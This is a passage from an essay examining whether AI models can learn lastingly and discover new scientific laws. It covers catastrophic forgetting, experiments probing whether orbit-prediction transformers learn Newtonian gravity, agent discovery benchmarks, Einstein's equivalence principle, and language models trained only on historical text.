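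Poor sample efficiency makes it more expensive to train models in skills that many people need, but they can still learn them. Patel describes AI companies hiring hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill. That would be an absurd way to teach one person, but a company can spread the expense over billions of uses. The expense becomes prohibitive when the examples don't exist, as with the unwritten routines of one small firm. A model then has to learn in context. It can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading the documentation once, as fast as any person, but it loses what it learned when the text leaves its context.

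### Learning that lasts

A deployed model's weights are fixed, so it can keep what it learns during use only as notes. Demis Hassabis wants assistants that change the model itself over time, but said in January 2026 that the technique "has not been cracked yet" (Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind’s AI Strategy*).

The main technical obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. The same weights serve many skills, so adjusting them for new material can damage what the model learned before. One remedy, replay, mixes old examples with the new ones, but requires access to the old data. Another, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty to the training error:

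(λ/2) Σᵢ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here θᵢ* is the old value of weight i, θᵢ is its new value, Fᵢ estimates how important the weight was for earlier tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Important weights therefore move less, which protects old skills but makes new ones harder to learn.

External memory avoids the problem by leaving the weights unchanged. *DYNA* (2026), for example, stores new information in a graph of linked facts for the model to consult. Such memory works well for a customer's preferences or the history of a project, and a long context can hold a whole manual. Neither is a full substitute for practice. The model has to find, read and apply its notes each time, just as someone with a French grammar book can look up the subjunctive but still has to work out every sentence.

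*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B, a small open model. In one test the model learned to use software tools, then to answer questions about finance, then biology. One method, which rewrote the model's instructions without changing its weights, raised its finance score by almost 40%, but nearly all of the gain disappeared during the biology stage. Forgetting can therefore happen in written instructions too, when new ones displace old ones. The only method that ended at or above its starting level on all three tasks was a form of self-distillation, in which the model learns new material while staying close to its own earlier answers.

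That caution was harmful when facts changed. The researchers trained the model on the new versions of 500 facts that had changed between monthly editions of Wikipedia. With self-distillation, its score on facts that had *not* changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 over three rounds. Reinforcement learning did best among the methods that update weights, but it gained only 1.6 points on average. It failed on a third test, predicting share prices from company reports, where the rewards were mostly noise.

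The most realistic test was a series of actions in an email program, each depending on the one before. A playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised a larger model's success on three-step series from 32% to 47%, but success was close to zero by ten steps. No method was best on every test. These were small models without long reasoning, so the results are a poor guide to what the leading companies could achieve.

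Forgetting may be easier to reduce than it sounds. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) found that it is concentrated in the vectors that score possible next tokens, mainly those for tokens that are rare in the new text. A one-line change to the program that adjusts the weights removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion parameters. Combined with replay, it removed 80% in one case.

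Lasting learning is the strongest of these candidates for C. Deployed models literally lack it because their weights are frozen, and making them larger won't change that. But this literal reading makes the third premise true only by definition. A more informative test would be whether a model with good notes improves as much as a new employee over several months in the same job. If it doesn't, companies can retrain it regularly, which costs more and takes longer than using notes but is a kind of continual learning.

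### Imitation and experience

Richard Sutton's objection would apply even if a model never forgot anything. In his 2025 interview with Patel, he argued that a language model learns what a person would say, whereas an animal learns what will happen. An infant waves its arms, sees the result and adjusts. Predicting the next token isn't a goal in Sutton's sense, because the prediction doesn't affect the world. Without a goal, no action is better than another, so a model can't use experience to correct what it does.

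His best evidence comes from Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from human games and then by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero used no human games, and it beat the version that had played Lee by 100 games to 0. Imitating people was unnecessary, and may even have held the earlier program back. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, and a program can play millions of games entirely on a computer.

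Sutton's account describes pretraining correctly. The usual reply is that reinforcement learning then supplies the goal and the feedback he says are missing. The model tries, for example, to write a program that passes its tests, and gets feedback on whether it succeeded. Patel made a similar point in the interview, using mathematics as his example. Sutton answered that working out what follows from mathematical assumptions is very different from learning how the empirical world behaves. His answer is fair for mathematics but less so for agents, which run commands on real computers and get errors they did not predict. The best models' results on ARC-AGI-3 also show that they can learn a game's rules by playing it.

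Reinforcement learning does depend on imitation in one respect, because a model can't learn from its own attempts unless some of them succeed. If one attempt in a million would work, a batch of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of containing a success. This is a large part of why companies pay for so many expert demonstrations. The learning also stops when the company releases the model, so the problem of fixed weights returns.

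The other difficulty is that real experience is slow to gather. A program can reduce the amount it needs by learning to predict its surroundings and then practising on its own predictions. One such system, EfficientZero V2, beat the human benchmark in 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours of play per game. But in a detective game that requires long exploration, it scored 100 points, compared with about 70,000 for people. Byrnes objects that practice on predictions should also count in any comparison with humans. He is right, but the system's results still show that computation can replace some real experience, at least in simple worlds.

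So Sutton has identified an ability that pretraining lacks, but the evidence mostly suggests that the current approach as a whole has that ability and needs more attempts to learn than people do. This is manageable when a computer can run and mark thousands of attempts, but harder in a kitchen, where each attempt takes minutes and some cause damage.

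## Experiments on whether prediction leads a model to the underlying law

Researchers can test Kim Jae-kyoung's comparison of AI with Kepler literally. They train a model to predict the motion of planets, then check whether it has learned anything about gravity. More generally, they ask whether learning to predict leads a model to form a world model, an internal representation of how a domain works that also supports predictions in new situations.

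In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. They recorded every body's position at intervals of a week or six months, and turned each coordinate into a token by sorting it into one of 7,000 bins about two million kilometres wide. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 20 billion of these tokens. The model predicted orbits in unfamiliar solar systems very well. Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeated the planet's last position.

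### The inductive bias probe

Good predictions don't show how a model makes them. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a learner's assumptions appear when it has to extrapolate from very little data. Their test, the inductive bias probe, is easiest to follow for a board game:

1. Choose a candidate world model, which assigns each input to a state. In a board game the input is a list of moves and the state is the resulting position, which several different lists can produce.
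2. Make up a task in which the answer depends only on the state, for example by giving each position a 0 or a 1 at random.
3. Fine-tune the model on 100 examples of this task, which means training it a little further, and record its answers for other inputs.
4. Go back to the original model and repeat with a new made-up task, 100 times in all.
5. Compare the answers. If the model extrapolates by state, two inputs in the same state should get the same answer, and inputs in different states should often get different ones.

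The probe needs both comparisons, because a model that always answered 0 would do perfectly on inputs in the same state.

For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The made-up answers were simple functions of these quantities. Vafa and colleagues compared the transformer with an "oracle", a program that received the state directly. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

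They also tested the force of gravity itself, which for a star and a planet with masses m₁ and m₂ at distance r is proportional to m₁m₂/r². After fine-tuning on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, the model predicted the rest poorly. Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, to summarise its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different laws. One was

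F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which doesn't mention distance at all. The oracle's predictions gave Newton's law every time.

These formulas show that the model's predictions did not follow one consistent law, but they probably don't describe what the network computes. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, and this search could use only addition, multiplication, sines, cosines, exponentials and inverses. A short formula fitted to scattered predictions will look strange regardless of what produced the predictions.

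Vafa and colleagues also tested three large language models: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, labelled only as "outcomes". The models had to predict the remaining outcomes, and mostly did badly. All three could have stated Newton's law, and if they had thought to use it, they would have needed only one known outcome to work out the others. This resembles Kuhn's students, who understand the chapter but can't do the exercises. But the test covered only five solar systems, and these models are now well out of date.

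### What a model knows about an Othello board

Vafa and colleagues also ran the probe on two simpler domains. In the first, a marker moves left, moves right or stays put on a line of up to five squares. The transformer's preferred move was always legal. But on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, it scored 0.48 for treating equal states alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. An LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

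The second was Othello, in which players place discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip their opponent's. It had supplied the best-known evidence *for* world models. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer only on lists of moves and found that they could read the board from its internal activations. When they changed the activations to flip a disc, the model's predicted moves changed to match, which showed that the model was using the information as well as storing it. Later studies found board positions in a chess-playing model, and the rough latitude and longitude of places in the language model Llama 2.

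The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on Othello chose a legal move 99.9% of the time, but this training did not improve its scores on the probe. It scored 0.70 and 0.62, compared with 0.71 and 0.84 for a transformer that started from random weights. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to draw the board, it often misplaced discs, but the board it drew frequently allowed exactly the same moves as the real one, so the model had kept the information it needed to choose a legal move.

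Their other results are more favorable to the model. When they fine-tuned it to predict which player had more discs, it was right 96% of the time, against 75% for the transformer that started from random weights, so it had evidently learned a lot about the board from predicting moves. A separate analysis, which Vafa and colleagues cite, describes an Othello model's internal computation as a "bag of heuristics". That would reconcile most of the findings, since a collection of local rules can track the board fairly well without becoming the basis for everything the model learns next.

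### From ellipses to forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the orbit model had failed and found that three fairly simple adjustments could change the outcome.

Liu and colleagues first replaced the bins with ordinary numbers, because the model had learned only roughly how the bins were ordered. Each bin starts out with a random vector, so the network has to learn during training that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. The best linear readout from the finished model's token vectors explained 86% of the variation in the true coordinates, too little to calculate distances accurately. In a simpler experiment with waves, using ten times as many bins required about 14 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

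That led to the compounding errors that Yann LeCun warned about, and after a while the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away. Liu and colleagues largely fixed this by adding random noise to the earlier positions during training, so that the model learned to make good predictions from slightly wrong positions.

The improved transformer predicted orbits by fitting ellipses. Getting accurate forces also required cutting its context, the number of earlier positions it could use, from 100 to 2.

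Two positions are enough because gravity sets a planet's acceleration, which makes Newton's law a second-order equation. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed. The last term adds the acceleration a(t), which depends only on where the planet is now. Calculating that acceleration is the natural way to predict the next position from the previous two.

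With more positions, there is an alternative. Every ellipse with the Sun at one focus satisfies

√(x² + y²) = p − ax − by

for some constants p, a and b. Three positions are enough to find the constants, and further positions average out the noise. The model can then continue the curve without calculating a force.

Liu and colleagues used linear probes to check which method each model had learned. A linear probe is a weighted sum of a model's activations, fitted to match some quantity without changing the model. The scores below are the share of that quantity's variation that the best probe explained.

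| Quantity | Context of 2 positions | Context of 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | About 0.9 |
| Shape and orientation of the ellipse | About 0.9 | 0.998 |

The ellipse-fitting model made better predictions because it was less sensitive to noise. A researcher who judged the models by accuracy alone would have chosen the Keplerian one. Liu and colleagues tried a context of two because they already knew that Newton's law is second-order. The assumption that only the recent past matters is very general, but here it gave the model part of the answer.

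A high probe score shows that a quantity is present in a simple form, but not that the model uses it. Showing that the model uses it would require an intervention like the one on the Othello model. Researchers also have to know which quantity to look for, so they could not have used linear probes to discover gravity before Newton. In this dataset the star always had the same mass, so the model could not learn how gravity depends on mass.

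### Whether the test damaged the model

Fine-tuning a model to test what it has learned also changes the model. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear probe before any fine-tuning. On unfamiliar orbits, the probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. A probe on the raw coordinates reached 0.45, so some of the first probe's accuracy came from what the network had computed. After fine-tuning of the kind Vafa and colleagues used, the correlation was 0.05.

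The fine-tuning examples all had a star of the same mass, and training on them removed much of the model's information about speed and distance. This looks like catastrophic forgetting. Fine-tuning can also make a model look better than it is by teaching it what it had not learned before. A network trained on simulated supernovas predicted them badly, and a linear probe found almost no trace of the gas's internal energy (a correlation of 0.21), but fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71.

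So the orbit model probably did contain some information about force, though only rough information, since the probe's estimates were wrong by 24.5% on average. Vafa and colleagues could reply that they were testing how the model learns new tasks. A physicist doesn't forget about distance after seeing some examples with the same star, they could say, and knowledge that disappears so easily isn't serving as a world model. I think that reply is fair, but it supports a narrower conclusion than the claim that the model had found nothing like Newton's physics.

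### Architecture, data, objective or scale

I think the model failed mainly because of its training data. Vafa and colleagues left out the planets' pull on one another and generated every orbit from Kepler's equation. Kepler's laws are therefore exactly true in the simulated data, which contain no falling stones or disturbed orbits for a theory of gravity to explain. The training objective added no incentive to find forces, since it rewarded only predicting the next position.

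The transformer architecture can't be the whole problem, because Liu and colleagues recovered accurate forces from a transformer. But the LSTM's better scores on the line of squares suggest that architecture does matter. Small scale also matters less than one might expect. In the wave experiment, more data improved the map of coordinates, but with diminishing returns, and longer token vectors soon stopped helping. Learning Newton's law would still do little to improve the predictions of a much larger model trained on the same perfect ellipses.

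This gives the third premise limited support. Training a model to predict more of the same kind of data may never lead it to the underlying law if a simpler description already predicts that data perfectly. But frontier models train on far more varied material, including physics textbooks, and reinforcement learning rewards them for solving problems. As agents, they can also run experiments to look for cases where the simpler description fails.

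### Agents that run their own experiments

Several recent benchmarks put agents in simulated worlds with unfamiliar laws, so that recalling known laws isn't enough. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes the Albert benchmark of ARIA, a British research funding agency. It has five worlds, based loosely on chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect, each with about five hidden rules. One copy of a model proposes hypotheses, another chooses which to test, and a third runs the experiment with simulated instruments, for up to 24 hours.

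GPT-5.5 found all five chemistry rules, and Gemini 3.5 Flash found all the causal rules. Neither model found more than three of the five rules in ecology, genetics or physics. Albert counts the best of three runs and doesn't penalise false rules, so wrong guesses don't lower a model's score.

*DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) requires a model to make good predictions and give a correct explanation. Some of its 22 worlds have invisible particles or forces that periodically reverse. Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the time on a single attempt and solved half the worlds within five attempts. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, but its explanations stopped improving after four rounds of experiments while its predictions kept getting better. Wiemann and colleagues suspect that it settled on a law early and then adjusted the numbers, much as a Ptolemaic astronomer might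 have done after a new observation of Mars.

*Unsatz* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) is the newest of these benchmarks and the most informative, because it separates a lack of data from a lack of ideas. An agent has a limited budget for experiments on a simulated system, such as two populations living on hidden resources. The agent writes the equations, and a separate program fits the coefficients. The score depends only on predictions for new conditions, including interventions and much longer runs, where a curve that merely fits the old data will usually fail.

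GPT-6 Astra solved 48 of 80 systems and Claude Fable 5.1 solved 38, while seven other models each solved 17 to 24. On the 64 systems without randomness, Astra solved 39, and conventional equation-finding programs and neural networks together solved 14. In 55% of the agents' failures, the experiments they had run gave them enough data to fit the true equations, but they had proposed equations of the wrong form.

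Some failures occurred because agents trusted a model that fit their data well. DeepSeek v4.1 Flash revised its model of one ecosystem and reduced the error on its own data by 76%. On the hidden tests, the error rose from 0.29 to 126 because the new equation let a population grow without limit. When an agent submitted more than one model in an investigation, the last predicted worse than an earlier one 46% of the time. The orbit experiments therefore carry over to frontier models in one respect, since fitting the available data better can still lead them away from the law.

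The earlier results don't set a limit on what such models can do. For most of the systems, Astra's equations passed tests well outside the range of its experiments, and it also worked out unfamiliar rules by experiment in the ARC-AGI-3 games. But a program can pass without capturing the true mechanism. Ji and colleagues found that 25 of the benchmark's 230 successful programs had a different number of hidden variables from the real system.

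In all three benchmarks, the agent is told there is a law to find. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed that hint in *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* They put models in a simulated room with balls and boxes, changed one law of physics, and invited the models to explore. Astra identified the changed law and supported it with experiments in 16.7% of runs, and eleven other models never did. When the researchers told Astra that the laws might differ and gave it a clue, its success rate rose to 28.6%.

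In one room, a red ball unexpectedly began to move. Astra postponed its planned experiment and found out why, while Gemini 3.7 Flash encountered something similar but carried on with its plan. This difference matters in Kuhn's account because an anomaly is useful only to someone who recognises it as one. Even Astra usually stopped after about 40 of its 100 turns, sometimes with questions unanswered, and allowing it 500 turns didn't help.

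People or programs assembled the laws of all these worlds from familiar ingredients, and in Ji and colleagues' benchmark the agents also receive a language that can express the correct equations. An agent can do well by combining concepts it already has, even when the combination is new.

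## Whether a language model could make Einstein's leap

Some advances in physics, however, required concepts that nobody had yet. Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, asks whether a language model with the knowledge available to Einstein could have invented general relativity. Zahavy thinks today's models could not. The argument has five steps:

1. Scientific discovery needs deduction, induction and abduction.
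2. Language models are good at induction and are quickly mastering deduction.
3. Neither could have given Einstein the principles of general relativity, because Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly.
4. Einstein reached those principles by abduction, which he did by imagining physical sensations.
5. Language models have no physical experience to draw on, so they can't do the same.

### Deduction, induction and abduction

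The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used a bag of beans to explain the three kinds of inference, of which only deduction guarantees a true conclusion from true premises. If every bean in a bag is white and a handful came from that bag, we can deduce that the handful is white. If we take out handful after handful and every bean is white, we can infer by induction that the whole bag is probably white. In abduction, we start with something that needs explaining. If we find white beans on a table beside a bag of white beans, we might infer that they came from the bag.

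In Peirce's example of abduction, we already know the rule about the bag. Zahavy's argument depends on extending the term to cover inventing a new rule. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions, but world models might* explains the difference. A doctor who picks the disease that best fits a patient's symptoms is using ordinary abduction, which Zahavy accepts language models can do. "Manipulative abduction" means inventing a cause that nobody has yet described in words.

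There is some evidence that models find it hard to infer new rules. In *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire*, Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann (2026) gave models a formal system, such as a minimal programming language, and a second version whose rules might have been altered. The models often noticed a change but struggled to identify which rules were different. When several changes interacted, they often found only some. These results don't show that models lack the skill entirely, and GPT-6 Astra has since recovered working equations for most of the systems in Ji and colleagues' benchmark.

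### From a falling man to curved space

In a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine, Einstein drew a diagram of how he thought scientific discovery works. *The Socratic PAUSE* (2026) explains that experience is at the bottom of the diagram, and scientists go from there to a theory's axioms, or basic principles. Einstein drew this step as a jump because no logical path leads from experience to the axioms. Scientists then use logic to derive predictions from the axioms, and they can check these predictions against experience.

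Zahavy follows the historian John Norton's account of how Einstein made the jump for gravity. In 1907 Einstein was writing a review of special relativity, which he had published two years earlier. Most of physics fitted the theory without much trouble, but Newton's gravity did not, because it acts instantly at any distance and special relativity allows no influence to travel faster than light.

Then Einstein had what he later called the happiest thought of his life, that someone falling from a roof feels no gravity. Acceleration can also mimic gravity. Suppose a physicist is in a closed lift far from any planet, and something pulls the lift upwards with acceleration g. If she lets go of a ball and a coin at the same height, the floor rises to meet them both at the same moment, as if they had fallen on Earth. According to Einstein's equivalence principle, gravity and acceleration have the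 same effects on everything within a small region.

The principle leads to surprising predictions. Suppose the lift has height h and a lamp on its floor. Light takes a time h/c to reach the ceiling, which by then is moving faster by gh/c. An observer on the ceiling therefore receives the light at a lower frequency, reduced by the fraction

gh / c²

If gravity has the same effects as acceleration, this must also happen in a tower on Earth, and to the ticks of a clock as well as to waves of light. A clock on a mountain 1,000 metres high therefore gains about 3.4 microseconds a year on one at sea level.

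It took Einstein eight years to turn the principle into a full theory. In 1912 he realised that he needed the mathematics of curvature, and asked his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, for help. They came very close to the final equations but rejected them, because they thought the equations did not reduce to Newton's law when gravity was weak and unchanging. They had wrongly assumed that such gravity would affect clocks but leave space flat. The theory they published in 1913 was much messier. It turned Mercury's orbit by an extra 18 arcseconds a century instead of the observed 43, and Einstein later found that it also failed for rotation. In November 1915 he went back to the earlier approach and submitted four papers in four weeks. The last one contained the equations that physicists still use. In modern notation, they are

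Rᵢₖ − ½ R gᵢₖ = (8πG/c⁴) Tᵢₖ

The left side describes the curvature of space and time, and the right side describes the energy and momentum of the matter there.

Zahavy thinks a current model could do much of the work behind general relativity. Given Einstein's principles, it could plausibly derive the equations and Mercury's orbit, and it might have found the 1913 mistake by searching systematically through the assumptions. But Zahavy thinks it could not have come up with the equivalence principle.

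### Whether Einstein had an error to work from

AI models learn by reducing errors, and Zahavy argues that Newton's theory left almost none to reduce. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that gravity accelerates all objects equally. The only known anomaly was Mercury's orbit, and an AI that only fitted observations would probably have kept Newton's theory and proposed an unseen planet, like Vulcan, to explain it.

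This is a good argument about curve-fitting, but it understates Mercury's importance to Einstein. In December 1907 he wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped a new theory of gravity would explain Mercury's orbit. He tested his 1913 theory against the orbit, and then his new equations in November 1915. The 43-arcsecond discrepancy was far too little to derive a theory from, but it could rule out a wrong one.

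Einstein also had a conflict between theories to work from. Zahavy acknowledges this, and thinks an AI that searched the literature for inconsistencies could plausibly have found such a conflict. But a contradiction can guide a search much as a wrong prediction can. In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) propose a program that suggests provisional axioms, works out their consequences, and revises the axioms when they contradict one another or the data. They call contradictions "analogous to a loss signal", loss being the error that training reduces. So the claim that Einstein had no error signal is true only if conflicts between theories don't count as one.

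Other physicists also saw the conflict. By 1913 Gunnar Nordström, in Finland, had a theory of gravity that agreed with special relativity and made all objects fall at the same rate. It was simpler than Einstein's, and the only observation against it was Mercury's orbit. Zahavy is therefore right that finding a contradiction is easier than choosing the right way to resolve it. A program that looked only for simplicity and consistency might have stopped at Nordström's theory.

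In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent light along two perpendicular paths to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, and found no effect. Zahavy writes that Einstein resolved the resulting contradictions with special relativity, but historians disagree about how much the experiment influenced him. His 1905 paper doesn't mention it by name, he later gave conflicting accounts, and the historian Gerald Holton argued in 1969 that its influence was small and indirect. If Holton was right, Einstein worked mainly from a conflict within theory in 1905 too. That would support Zahavy's view that great theories don't come from fitting data, but it would also make the search for contradictions more important, and language models may be able to help with that.

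### Whether the leap needs a body

The weakest step is the one from Einstein's imagined sensations to the claim that a model needs something like them. Simple algebra gives the same result as imagining the lift. Inside the accelerating lift, the height y of a released ball above the floor obeys

d²y/dt² = −g

On Earth, Newton's theory gives

mᵢ d²y/dt² = −m_g g

where mᵢ is inertial mass, which measures how strongly the ball resists acceleration, and m_g is gravitational mass, which measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Experiments show that the two are equal, so they cancel, and the equations are the same. Newton even noted in the *Principia* that objects which all accelerate equally in the same direction move relative to one another as if they were not accelerating. Einstein's new step was to treat this match as a law that also applied to light and clocks, and not as a coincidence.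 Physicists had had bodies for two centuries without taking that step.

Einstein said that words seemed to play no role in his thinking, but someone else might have reached the equivalence principle in another way. *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) accepts that physical experience can lead to new hypotheses and has helped people create scientific concepts. It rejects only the claim that a reasoner must have a body in continuous contact with the world. *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) cites Farmer's suggestion that the equivalence principle may be a case of "identity abduction", or recognising that two separately developed ideas describe the same thing. Inertial and gravitational mass fit this description, and physicists had written about both. But neither paper shows that a language model could have made the connection, and *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* adds that models' abduction becomes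 unreliable as problems become more complex and less familiar.

Zahavy proposes giving AI a simulated world to experiment in. DeepMind's Genie, for example, generates scenes in which a user or an agent can act, so a later version might let an AI cut the lift's cable and see what happens. *Einstein World Models* (2026) suggests letting language models request short video simulations while they reason. Such tools could help a model explore a mechanical problem. But Einstein's crucial step concerned light, and light crossing a lift three metres wide falls by less than the width of a proton. A simulator could not have learned that effect from video, so the model would have had to propose the principle before the simulation could show its effects.

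### Better predictions and old categories

Shalyt and colleagues have a different worry, that AI in physics has developed in the opposite order from physics itself. Ancient astronomers predicted eclipses from repeating cycles, Kepler found equations, and Newton and Einstein found principles that explained the equations. In the 1970s, AI programs such as BACON searched for equations. The best-known recent systems, such as AlphaFold for protein shapes and GraphCast for the weather, make very accurate predictions without producing any equation. On this comparison, GraphCast is closer to the ancient astronomers than to Kepler, to whom Kim Jae-kyoung likened AI.

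Shalyt and colleagues sort discoveries in physics into new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. In July 2026 they could list AI discoveries of the first two kinds but none of the third, which includes general relativity. They attribute the trend towards prediction alone to incentives and practical choices, so the trend isn't evidence of a limit on AI. Some of their examples also go against it, including formulas for particle collisions that language models had recently helped to find.

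Their explanation for the missing discoveries is more useful. New ideas are easy to produce, but it is hard to judge which strange idea deserves years of work. Physicists rarely write down how they judge this, so models have little to learn from. Training also pushes models towards answers that most experts would find plausible. Reinforcement learning would have trouble teaching this judgement, since Einstein's idea took eight years to succeed and a model needs feedback on thousands of attempts.

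Djajadikerta argues in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* that training limits a model to the categories people used to collect its data. In the nineteenth century, the English statistician William Farr believed that foul air caused cholera, and found that districts at about the level of the Thames had the most deaths. Djajadikerta says that an AI trained on Farr's records would have predicted the next outbreak well but could never have discovered a microorganism in the water, because nobody had recorded one. The likely result is "hypernormal science", in which researchers get better at prediction within current theories and worse at asking new kinds of questions.

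In his cholera data, Farr also recorded where districts got their water. When Bingham, Verlander and Cheal reanalysed his figures with modern statistics in 2004, they found that the water supply was important. With a good enough program, Londoners might therefore have learned to change their water supply, which would have saved many lives, though finding the microbe still required a microscope.

Djajadikerta's argument applies best to systems with fixed inputs. DeepMind's GNoME, for example, proposed 2.2 million new materials, mostly by swapping elements within known crystal structures. An agent that can request new measurements is less restricted, but someone or something still has to judge its ideas. If the judge is another model that rewards agreement with accepted science, a new framework will score badly. *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?* (2026) reports a related problem in simulated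 universes, where a model's prior knowledge of science can lead it back to a familiar law that the researchers have deliberately changed. The experiment did not test a program without that knowledge, so the cause is still uncertain.

### The Einstein test

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Demis Hassabis proposed training an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). Hassabis said that if it could, that would be AGI. Business Chief's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as adding that today's systems "clearly would not be capable of doing that".

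To test the jump itself, the model's library would have to stop before the end of 1907, the year Einstein published the equivalence principle. He returned to the principle in a 1911 paper, which predicted that starlight passing the Sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds. A model with a complete library up to the end of 1911 would already have the idea that Zahavy thinks no language model could reach. It would still have to find the mathematics, which Zahavy thinks a model could plausibly do.

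*The Industrialization of Research* (2026) suggests a version of the test in which an AI with a training cutoff of 1905 would have to discover special relativity. The paper argues that a language model is unlikely to do this, because it recombines what it has learned and Einstein had to abandon the accepted framework. But Einstein kept much of that framework, including Lorentz's equations, which he derived from two principles. Existing physics would have given a model most of what it needed for special relativity, though Lorentz and Poincaré had the same material and did not give up the ether.

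In May 2026 five researchers proposed a stricter procedure. A committee would choose the historical breakthrough only after developers had submitted their system, so that nobody could design the system around it, and would then assemble the knowledge of the period. The AI could request experiments, and experts would supply the results if the equipment of the time could have produced them. To pass, the AI would have to produce a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

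Formal equivalence is a poor test of whether an AI has rediscovered special relativity, because an AI that reproduced Lorentz's theory, including the ether, might pass without revising the concept of time. The judges would have to ask how the AI interpreted its equations.

### Models that have never heard of Einstein

Michael Hla made the best-known attempt in March 2026. He trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, described experimental findings to it, and asked it to explain them. A modern model graded the answers. Hla was right to interpret the results cautiously. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) reports that the base version of his model, GPT-1900, did no better than guessing on the harder of two sets of multiple-choice school science questions.

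| Model | Latest text | Parameters | Training text | Harder school science questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion tokens | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion tokens | 27.9% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | About 36 trillion tokens | 51.6% |

Random guessing would score about 25%. Some of the questions assume modern knowledge, which puts the older models at a disadvantage, but a model at this level could not reform physics.

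Later historical models haven't settled the question. Hla's *GPT-1905* describes a second model of the same size, trained on about 40 billion tokens of pre-1905 text, but gives no results on relativity. Luo and colleagues built TypewriterLM, whose 1913 cutoff is close to the one Hassabis suggested, and tested its general ability and its knowledge of historical events.

The largest of these models, talkie, learned from text published before 1931. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) mention Hassabis's question in *Introducing talkie*, but their model can't be used to answer it, because general relativity was already world news by 1919. They suggest testing it on later inventions, such as the helicopter and Alan Turing's theory of computation. So far they have tested whether it can learn to write programs in Python, a programming language, from a few examples. Given a program that shifts each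 letter of a message forward five places, talkie changed a plus sign to a minus to write one that shifts the letters back. All its correct programs were simple one-liners or small changes to the examples. Performance improved slowly as the models got larger.

### Too little text and too many clues

Old text is scarce and often badly transcribed. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions, and that simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Little of the text is science. Royal Society papers make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training data. The collection is also in English, while Einstein and many of his colleagues wrote in German.

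Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. That version of ChatGPT could not do original physics even after training on much of the web, so a historical model's failure would be very weak evidence about what GPT-6 Astra can do. Astra itself can't be tested this way because its training data already includes Einstein's theory.

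Modern knowledge can also leak into supposedly historical models. An old book may have a new introduction or the wrong date in a library catalogue, and transcription software sometimes inserts modern facts that weren't in the original. Facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the Second World War leaked into talkie. Leaks can also occur when developers teach a model to hold a conversation, and talkie's developers used Claude as both a practice partner and a judge. Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule for their sample conversations, in which an answer could use only basic words such as "the" and words from the old passage it was based on. A few leaks hardly matter for a model that imitates Victorian letters, but one editor's footnote about curved space could ruin a test of whether a model could arrive at relativity.

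Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1911 doesn't solve the problem, because such instructions don't reliably remove later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). Disguising the theories by changing names can also fail. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a model five pairs of scientific explanations, three of them historical, and asked which explanation in each pair reinterpreted the existing theory. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names. With the names replaced, its overall accuracy fell to about 50%, which is chance, but it still chose Einstein over Lorentz every time because it recognised the square root in the equations.

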